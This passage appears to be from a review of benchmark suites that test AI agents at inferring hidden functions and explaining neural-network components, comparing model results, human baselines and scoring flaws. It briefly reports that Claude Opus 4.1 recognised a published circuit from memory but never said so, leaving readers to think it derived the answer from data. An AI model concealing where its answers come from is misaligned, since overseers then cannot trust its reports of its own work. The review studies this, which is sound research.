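If every prediction is right, the model has solved the task. Otherwise it continues, for up to 20 rounds on string functions and 30 on numeric ones. Only the scratchpad and the record of past queries carry over between rounds. The model can run Python once per step, so unlike FIND's agents, it can check a hypothesis against its data.

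Wu and colleagues tested ten models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first. It succeeded in 74 of 80 attempts (92.5%), with four attempts at each of the 20 functions, and needed half as many queries as the next most efficient model to solve 60% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also scored well, but it had only two trials. The published error bars are 50% confidence intervals, about a third as wide as the usual 95% intervals, so the smaller differences between models are less certain than they look.

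The suite leaves little room for better models to score higher. Wu and colleagues meant to include some functions that no model could solve, but two such functions among the 20 would have limited every score to 90%. Gemini 3 Pro scored above that, so it can have failed at most one function in all four trials.

### Three queries for a linear function and four for a cubic

Gemini 3 Pro found 3a − 10b + 5c after three queries and 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 after four. Wu and colleagues call these the minimum numbers of queries needed to define a linear function with no constant term and a cubic, respectively. Each query gives one equation. The linear function has three unknown coefficients and the cubic has four, so that many queries, with suitable inputs, are enough to find any coefficients if the interpreter already knows the function's form.

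If it doesn't know the form, they are not enough. Suppose the three queries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which return 3, −10 and 5. For any number d, the function

(3 − d)a + (−10 − d)b + (5 − d)c + d

returns the same three values. A fourth query, (0, 0, 0), would return d and show whether there is a constant term. The cubic has a similar problem, because there is always a polynomial of degree three or less that passes through four given points. Four outputs cannot show that the function is a cubic at all.

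The coefficients can still provide a clue. If Gemini had queried 0, 1, 2 and 3, it would have seen 3, 2, 19 and 90. The cubic through these points has whole-number coefficients, which happens for only about one in 12 random sets of four whole numbers. Gemini also had little to lose by guessing, since a wrong prediction only leads to another round.

If the coefficients are known to be small whole numbers and the function accepts large inputs, three and four are also not true minimums, because one query can be enough. At x = 100, the cubic returns 5,910,203, which equals 6 × 1,000,000 − 9 × 10,000 + 2 × 100 + 3. No other whole-number coefficients between −49 and 50 give that result. Likewise, the linear function returns 49,003 at (1, 100, 10,000), which is enough to work out all three coefficients. Gemini's short solutions are impressive mainly because it guessed the right form so early.

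### Sorted strings and a false rule

One string function in BBQ-Bench finds the letter in the input that comes first in the alphabet and moves it forward by one place, moves the second by two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept querying strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. It concluded that the function moves the first letter from the left by one place, the second by two, and so on. On sorted strings, the two rules always agree:

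| Input | True rule | GPT-4.1's rule |
|---|---|---|
| abc | bdf | bdf |
| cab | fbd | dce |
| zyxw | dbzx | aaaa |

Each sorted string seemed to confirm the false rule but supported the true one equally well. GPT-4.1 kept its rule for all 20 queries. Near the end it tried an unsorted string beginning with "zyxw". Its rule predicts an output beginning with "aaaa", which the true function can't produce, but GPT-4.1 missed the contradiction. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the confirming evidence that had built up by then. GPT-4.1 may also never have computed its rule's prediction, which would have taken only a line of Python.

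GPT-5.1 made a similar mistake with the function that counts letters later in the alphabet than their neighbours. It decided early on that only the pattern of repeated letters mattered, so it queried strings made mostly of a and b. After 100 queries, its main observation was about the substring "ab". Wu and colleagues call this unrelated to the true function, but GPT-5.1 had found a real pattern in a very unrepresentative set of strings. In a string of only a and b, any letter the function counts is a b, and it comes right after an a unless it is the first letter.

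General warnings against confirmation bias did not prevent such errors in *Numberwang*, but more specific instructions seem to help. *Failing to Falsify* tested 11 model versions on rules about three numbers. Under one prompt, the model had to pick a property of its last test and build a new triple with the opposite property. Under another, it had to work out two complementary rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. For the six versions that reason at length before answering, these prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. The first prompt would have suited GPT-4.1 well, because the obvious opposite of a sorted string is an unsorted one.

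### When more data lowered the success rate

GPT-4.1's results on the same string function varied widely. In one trial it found the rule from the exemplars alone, and in another it failed after 50 queries. Wu and colleagues then ran ten more trials with a limit of 20 queries. GPT-4.1 succeeded in four of them, after 3, 7, 9 and 17 queries, and failed in the other six.

To find out whether the queries helped, they ran 200 trials in which GPT-4.1 saw only the exemplars. They also ran ten trials of up to 50 queries in which the scratchpad did not carry over, so that an early mistake in the model's notes could not mislead it later.

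| Condition | Correct guesses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 13 of 200 attempts | 6.5% |
| Queries, with scratchpad | 4 of 182 rounds | 2.2% |
| Queries, without scratchpad | 1 of 219 rounds | 0.5% |

The one success without the scratchpad came before the model had made any queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the additional data made GPT-4.1 perform worse, because it found patterns in the data that did not hold in general. This resembles the overcomplication that Geng and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

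The difference between 13 of 200 and 4 of 182 is weaker evidence than it looks. If all the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the 182 rounds came from only ten trials, and rounds in the same trial share most of their data, so a model misled in round 5 will probably still be misled in round 6. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the stated limits, because at one query per round the ten trials with the scratchpad would have had 156 rounds.

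The result without the scratchpad depends even more on how one counts attempts. If the roughly 210 rounds were independent, the exemplars-only rate would have produced around 14 successes, and zero would be overwhelming evidence of harm. If each of the nine failed trials counts as one attempt instead, the probability of nine failures in a row is 55%. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases.

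The success rate per round can also mislead. GPT-4.1 solved four of the ten trials with queries and the scratchpad, compared with 6.5% in one attempt from the exemplars. It did better partly because it could guess again after each round. At the 6.5% rate, twenty independent attempts from the exemplars alone would include at least one success about 74% of the time, so starting afresh might have worked better than querying. But that strategy only works if the interpreter is told when it has guessed right, which doesn't happen with a real neuron.

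GPT-4.1 chose the additional data itself, which also matters. If most of its queries were sorted strings, as in the run Wu and colleagues describe, those strings could not distinguish the true rule from the false one, and they outnumbered the exemplars that could. Wu and colleagues did not try adding random strings instead, which would have shown whether more data is harmful in general or only when it is one-sided.

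Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more examples hurt performance. *InductionBench* (2025), a test with simple string functions, found that performance dropped as models received more input-output pairs. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o levelled off without getting worse. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on mathematics with altered rules, GPT-4o-mini reached 47.3% accuracy with 512 examples, well below its 71.4% when given the rule and no examples. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples (87.7%) than with the rule (83.7%). The harm may therefore mostly affect older models. The evidence from BBQ-Bench covers one older model on one function.

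### Who sets the human baseline?

Wu and colleagues also gave their 20 tasks to 12 first-year MIT students who knew nothing about the functions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several other models scored higher than the students, while the Claude models scored lower. The students had to describe the function in words, whereas the models only had to predict its outputs. This probably favoured the models, because a model could pass without fully understanding the rule it used.

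*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to disclose such differences, along with the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. *Mystery Functions* (Huang, 2020) shows why the participants' background matters. Huang asked students at two American universities, Indiana and Brown, to work out hidden functions by querying them. The Indiana students came from a pool for psychology experiments, and only 4% were studying a computing subject. The Brown students were taking a software engineering course. The table gives the share of meaningful answers that were completely or almost completely correct.

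| Hidden function | Indiana | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a list | 73% | 87% |
| Median of a list | 15% | 70% |
| Whether the sum of a list is odd (true or false) | 16% | 82% |
| Remainder when the sum is divided by 2 | 13% | 83% |
| Sum of the whole numbers from a to b | 0% | 57% |
| x(x − 1)/2 | 17% | 45% |

The gap would be wider if it included answers that did not describe a function, which made up a third to a half of the answers from Indiana and very few from Brown. A model that solved half of these functions would easily beat the Indiana group but lose to the Brown group. Even among ten online workers with programming experience, fewer than half recognised a function that checks for palindromes in a pilot. The MIT students' score is best treated as that of a small, able group, and people with more practice at such puzzles might do better.

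The other two suites have weaker baselines. Function Deduction's baseline is the recollection of someone who helped build it. *Numberwang* reports four informal rounds that its researchers played against each other, finding the rules in 2 to 11 turns. It also compares its models with Wason's students, about 20% of whom found the rule on their first announcement. According to *Failing to Falsify*, 21 of the 29 students (72%) eventually found it. Numberwang accepts one final answer, so the 20% figure is the fairer comparison. BBQ-Bench lets a model try again after every round, which is closer to the conditions behind the 72% figure.

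### Reading the rule off the test

Another BBQ-Bench function returns 1 if the input contains "ab" and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.1's exemplars included "jav", which gives 0, and "pabee", which gives 1. Its leading hypothesis was about repeated letters, which is reasonable given the double "e" in "pabee". During the test it switched to the correct rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the switch to the number of test inputs that contained "ab", and found many similar cases in other runs.

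The inference is a good one because only about 0.6% of random five-letter strings contain "ab", so several of them in a short test are unlikely to be there by accident. The person who wrote the test knew the rule and chose inputs to check it, so the inputs reveal the rule even without any outputs.

When interpreters answer with predictions, it is hard to keep the test inputs from revealing the function. Wu and colleagues designed their tests so that only a model that had identified the function could pass. For the function that returns 1 for numbers above 58, such a test must include 58 and 59, or a model that put the threshold at 57 or 59 could pass. But a model given 57, 58, 59 and 60 can infer where the threshold is. Random test inputs would reveal less, but few of them would fall near the threshold, and hardly any random strings would contain "ab".

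Test inputs reveal the most about functions that return yes or no. A test containing (3, 4, 5) and (5, 12, 13) practically gives away the function that recognises Pythagorean triples, the whole-number sides of right-angled triangles. Seeing "cab" and "zyxw" reveals little about the function that moves letters by their alphabetical rank, because the model still has to produce the whole output string. Some of the tasks that models solved with few or no queries may therefore reflect their ability to infer a function from the test inputs more than their ability to experiment.

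BBQ-Bench does prevent a cruder form of the problem, in which a model queries the test inputs in the next round. The model writes its scratchpad before it sees the test inputs, and those inputs don't carry over. The student quiz had this problem at Indiana, where students could go back after a wrong answer, query the same input and return with the right output. Huang banned this at Brown, but warned that students could still pass the three-question quiz without understanding the function. If a function has only two outputs, guessing gets all three answers right one time in eight.

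Wu and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask for code or a written explanation instead of predictions. With code, the model would never see the test inputs, so the test could safely include inputs that hint at the rule. If researchers keep predictions, they could ask the model to write down its rule before the test, then check whether its predictions follow from that rule. GPT-5.1 would have written something about repeated letters and then predicted outputs for "ab".

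## What the suites test and what they leave out

The suites range in size from ten rules in Numberwang to more than 2,000 functions in FIND. In the table, FIND has a row for each of its four kinds of function. A "no" under noise or corrupted regions means the suite's creators describe none.

| Suite | Functions and their source | Who chooses the inputs | Noise | Corrupted regions | Form of answer | Scoring |
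|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron puzzles | 19 records, handmade at OpenAI | The puzzle's author | No | No | Words | Similarity to the intended explanation |
| SASC's text modules | 54, from the topics of text datasets | SASC's software | In one of three settings | No | Words | Word lists, corrected by hand |
| FIND, numeric | 1,000, from a generator | Interpreter | 15% of functions | 15% of functions | Words, interval bounds and code | Error of the code |
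| FIND, strings | 1,000, from a generator | Interpreter | No | No | Words and code | Exact matches and unit test |
| FIND, neurons | 200, from Wikidata concepts | Interpreter, testers or both | No | No | Words | Unit test |
| FIND, relations | 75, from Wikidata facts | Interpreter, testers or both | No | 50 of 75 | Words | Unit test |
| Geng and colleagues (2025) | 100 list programs, 46 languages, one equation with hidden weights | Chance, then the interpreter | No | No | Words, or numbers for the equation | Judge, or error of the numbers |
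| CodeARC | 1,114, from coding exercises | GPT-4o for ten, then the interpreter | No | No | Code | Counterexample oracle |
| PAU | 741, from published code benchmarks | Interpreter, after two exemplars | No | No | Words | Judge, and code written from the description |
| ORACLE | 96 systems, coded by language models | Interpreter | False answers in one puzzle | No | Mostly predictions | Correct answers |
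| Function Deduction | Whole-number functions from OpenAI | Interpreter | No | No | Predictions | Correct answers |
| Numberwang | 10 rules about lists of numbers | Interpreter, after three examples | No | No | Words | Judge |
| BBQ-Bench | 20, written by its creators | Interpreter, sometimes after examples | No | No | Predictions | All predictions correct |

An agent that labels a real neuron has to form a hypothesis from examples, choose queries that could prove it wrong, and state the rule. FIND, CodeARC, PAU, Numberwang, and the functions from Geng and colleagues test all three steps. The neuron puzzles don't test the choice of queries. In BBQ-Bench, Function Deduction, and most of ORACLE, an interpreter can succeed without stating the rule.

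The suites differ most in how exact an answer must be. FIND's unit test often accepts a vague description, while CodeARC can reject a program for handling one unusual input differently. Comparing scores across suites is therefore a poor way to judge which functions are harder.

Few functions have noise, and fewer have corrupted regions. Only FIND deliberately corrupts functions, about 200 of the more than 4,400 in the table, and missing the corruption lowers an interpreter's score only slightly. Corruption is arguably more important than noise for interpretability. A trained network normally returns the same activation each time it reads the same text, so there is no random error to average out, but real components do have many inputs on which their usual description fails. CodeARC tests something similar, because ordinary Python code also has special cases.

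### What real components have that the functions lack

**Weights and activations.** ORACLE shows some intermediate values, but in the other suites the interpreter sees only inputs and outputs, even for the 150 FIND functions that are small neural networks. The dataset includes the weights of these networks, and Schwettmann and colleagues mention in a footnote that another version could let the interpreter examine them. If a unit computes ReLU(2x − 14), anyone who can read its weight and bias knows that it switches on at x = 7, while an interpreter that can only query the function has to search for that point.

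Researchers who study a neuron in GPT-2 can read its weights and switch it off to see how the model's predictions change. A FIND function isn't part of anything larger, so an interpreter can describe when it responds but not what purpose the response serves.

A FIND neuron receives one word at a time and returns a number, such as 0.98 for "bus", so it doesn't test whether a method can describe behaviour that depends on a longer context. For example, GPT-2 has attention heads that help it complete "Ann and Tom reached the café, and Tom handed a menu to" by finding "Ann" earlier in the sentence and copying it. Querying such a head with the single word "Ann" would not reveal this, because its behaviour depends on which name occurs twice.

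To study these heads, an agent has to write whole sentences and change one thing at a time. For instance, Haklay and colleagues' agent replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether the head depended on human names. SASC's modules accept long texts, but SASC mostly queries them with three-word phrases.

The most complicated FIND neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as time or winter sports. None involves more than two concepts or joins concepts with AND. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature in a Gemma-2 model whose best explanation, informal French in discussions of technical problems, joins several conditions with AND. An interpreter can find two concepts joined by OR separately, since a single word from either gives a high output. With AND, formal French and English troubleshooting might both give low outputs, and the interpreter would have no sign that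 each was partly right.

The feature's first label, written in one pass, mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed the French. The later explanation is better supported, though nobody knows whether it is complete.

The suites largely leave out rules that nobody has a name for. FIND takes its neurons' concepts from a database of named concepts, Singh and colleagues started from keyphrases, and people wrote CodeARC's functions to solve exercises set by others. A short correct answer therefore nearly always exists, and it has probably appeared in a language model's training data. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found another Gemma-2 feature for which "coding snippets and equations", "medical research" and "pharmacology and geometry terms" all remained plausible descriptions. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or to one pattern that has no ordinary name.

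An interpreter that expects familiar answers can make serious mistakes on such cases. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without saying what they classified. One network sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude took it for a classifier of animal photos from CIFAR-10, a very common dataset, and named one output "frog", though the feature supporting that output responded most strongly to trees.

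Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network that really was trained on CIFAR-10. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs from the numbers, but it named them from memory according to the usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. These tests were mostly single runs with one model, but a suite made only of familiar concepts would reward the same reliance on remembered labels.

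Parts of a model can interact or duplicate each other. Khan and colleagues studied ten components of Llama-3-8B that help it add three numbers. Some of the model's attention heads provide redundant routes for the same information. Other components appear to hold the answer, but intervening on them has little effect on the output.

A FIND function can have two parts, such as reversing a string and then replacing a letter, but the interpreter sees only their combined output and never has to work out what each contributes. This can be hard in a network where two components do the same job. Suppose heads A and B can both pass on the number 7. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other still supplies the number. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and only removing both shows the mistake. Ten components have 45 pairs to test,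 and the largest circuit in Haklay and colleagues' study, with 64 heads, has 2,016.

These suites would give an interpreter no extra credit for reporting uncertainty. When several explanations fit a feature about equally well, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent flags the feature and reports all of them, which is useful to a person auditing a network. In these suites, an interpreter that has seen only "France" give "Paris" and "Japan" give "Tokyo" could truthfully answer "the capital or the largest city", but it would do at least as well by guessing "the capital". If it had to write code, it would have to choose one.

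Testers could reward honesty by asking for a probability p that the answer is right, and giving 1 − (1 − p)² points for a right answer and 1 − p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

This is highest when p = q, so the interpreter gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. Filbry and colleagues did measure probabilities in their protein task, but the model started with a complete list of candidates.

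Current models would benefit from an incentive to admit uncertainty. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave models the weights of networks that play simple video games. As a control, they shuffled the weights, which removes the information about the game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still answered "Pac-Man" in seven of eight cases, with a median confidence of 80%.

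### Necessary but not sufficient

Schwettmann and colleagues accept that FIND leaves out much of interpretability. They say it tests abilities that are "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the ultimate test of a method is whether it produces useful insights about real models. They also argue that clean, simple benchmarks with known answers were a major driver of progress in language models, and hope FIND will do the same for interpretability.

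The claim that these abilities are necessary is convincing for an agent that can only query a component, but less certain for one that can read weights. In one of Goworek and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra had written a network that plays the video game Breakout, choosing every weight itself. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra then separately translated the network into Python from its weights, without permission to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks, which is proved by its missing connections and which queries could only have suggested.

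However, that network was unusually easy to read, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and its units worked like on/off switches. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games in the ordinary way, Astra could tell where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. It often named a familiar game whose rules did not fit. Agents therefore still need to form and test hypotheses about trained networks, which FIND measures.

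It is harder to judge whether FIND has led to the hoped-for progress. Nobody appears to have published FIND scores for recent models, so the suite has not driven progress as popular benchmarks do, through developers competing to beat earlier scores. Its influence is easier to see in the newer suites that cite it.

Schwettmann and colleagues also planned to add white-box problems, in which the interpreter could look inside a composed function and label each computation in it. One real circuit they proposed including was the one in GPT-2 that identifies which person receives something, as in the sentence about Ann and Tom. There is no sign that they added these problems. MIT CSAIL lists no later version of FIND, and their public record of the dataset dates from June 2023. Haklay and colleagues' study does include the GPT-2 circuit.

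### Published circuits as an answer key

Using real circuits avoids the complaint that FIND's functions are artificial, but Haklay and colleagues found that it makes the correct answers less certain. Their agent receives a circuit that human experts have already located and explains one component at a time. It can check which words a head attends to, replace a component's output with the output from another text, and identify which words the model's internal values make more likely. It used these tools about 14 times per component. Another model then matched its explanations to the experts' descriptions.

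Some of the expert labels were doubtful. One example was the "previous-token head" that fitted its name only 42% of the time. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, the agent also found several heads that did not consistently do what the published analysis described. In such cases, an agent can lose marks for reporting its evidence accurately.

Memorisation was harder to notice. Claude Opus 4.1 knew the published circuit for the Ann-and-Tom task from memory, but never said that it recognised the circuit while analysing it. Most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and some did not match the published findings, so someone reading only its answers could easily have concluded that it had worked them out from the data.

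To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only scrambled data. Its accuracy changed little up to about α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply. Memory alone can't explain the drop, because an agent that ignored its data would do equally well at every value. Accuracy may have held steady before the drop because the agent remembered the answer or because it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

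Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads, and a standard measure called the silhouette score shows how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each head it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for a tight, well-separated group and negative for a head that belongs elsewhere. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five circuits tested. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

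The agent can't raise this score by repeating a published description, although it could still do so by remembering a published grouping. The bigger limitation is that the score doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and be wrong about what every group does.

Another way to avoid expert labels is to test whether a proposed circuit can reproduce the model's output on its own. Researchers keep the circuit running, replace the signals from the rest of the model, often with signals from another text, and measure how closely the output matches the original. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Geng mentioned earlier) compared pairs of equally large circuits to see whether the one that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts also scored higher on this test. For circuits found by four automated methods, the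 worse one scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

The same reversals occurred in small networks with known mechanisms. Even with the usual replacement signals, the rate among deliberately altered circuits ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%, depending on the task. One cause is that the replacements change what the circuit's parts receive, so the score partly depends on how well the circuit handles unfamiliar inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. Knowing the ground truth therefore does not ensure that a score is reliable, as FIND's unit test also shows.

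### Planted functions that agents can open

In June 2026, Khan and colleagues came closest to the extension that FIND never received. They used networks that follow known programs, which avoids both doubtful labels and findings that models may have memorised. Existing software had turned each program into a network, and other researchers had then retrained the networks to make their weights look more natural while keeping each component's role. Khan and colleagues used the programs to label 163 components in 84 networks. They left out two versions of the Ann-and-Tom task because models might remember the published circuit.

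One of the networks computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each "x" and another combines the results into a running fraction. The agent receives a few examples of the whole network's behaviour and the location of each component. It then observes a component, proposes a function for that component, and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. Finally, it assigns one of five role names, describes the component in words, and states what the whole network does.

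| Model | Correct role names | Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role names are easier to guess than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same one, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The descriptions are the better test. Two language models marked each description, and the lower mark counted. On a sample, these marks agreed well with human marks.

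On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from what they had observed. They failed more often at testing those hypotheses properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude designed weaker tests, though its code usually ran. The black-box suites cannot reveal this kind of failure because a query needs little or no programming and always returns an output.

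Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, attempt 31 of the networks without their procedure. It described the overall task correctly just as often, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Part of this white-box suite can therefore be solved as a black-box test, and a correct description of the task is weak evidence that an agent understood the network.

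The same agents then explained the ten components in Llama-3-8B that help it add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the planted networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer. This result comes from a single circuit, but it supports Schwettmann and colleagues' caution that success on artificial functions is not enough. The planted networks have only two components on average, so they give agents little practice with backups and misleading signals.

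Two other suites from 2026 plant a known answer inside a larger network. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might approve a request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Each rule uses one to four of ten listed facts. GPT-5.1 receives ten random decisions and writes a rule, which another model uses to predict further decisions. Some versions also give GPT-5.1 the output of a tool for inspecting the network's internals.

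Every version uses the same ten decisions, so this design shows how much the internal access adds. For networks not trained to explain themselves, the decisions alone gave 75.0% accuracy. The best tool, which estimates how strongly each fact influences the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and most other tools made little difference. According to Zhong and colleagues, those tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input, regardless of how much they mattered to the decision.

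Better reasoning about the ten decisions could have produced part of the gain. A simple program that knew the rules were decision trees reached 77.1% without using the network's internals. The internal tool helped more with identifying which facts mattered, raising that score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For the most complex rules, every approach that used a language model scored between 57% and 61%. Those rules have 16 branches, so ten decisions miss at least six of them. The interpreter also could not choose its own queries, and being able to do so might have helped it more than any of the tools.

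Like *Pando*, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, offers evidence that looking inside a model may add little. It reports that current tools do not clearly improve interpretability agents. These tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The review adds that a description based only on behaviour can still be valuable if it lets people predict what the model will do on new inputs.

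The strongest recent models seem able to use weights directly. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) contains 42 trained networks with up to 230 million parameters, each with two or three planted bugs. An agent can read and edit the weights but may run the network only 50 times, and it isn't told that the network has been changed. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. The next best model recovered 49%, and several others recovered less than 10%.

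The bugs in this suite are designed to hide each other, so it has the interacting parts that the black-box suites lack. In a small example, one bug mirrors the patterns that six units detect, and the other mixes up the connections from those units to the next layer. Repairing either bug alone recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. Most agents found the bugs, but many then undid a correct repair because the score had not yet improved. They took this as evidence against their hypothesis, which was right but incomplete.

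On a subset of nine networks, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. The suite scores only the repair, so an agent can get full marks without explaining what the bugs did. Agents write a one-line hypothesis before each piece of code, which Faro and colleagues use to study where the agents go wrong, but the hypotheses don't count toward the score.
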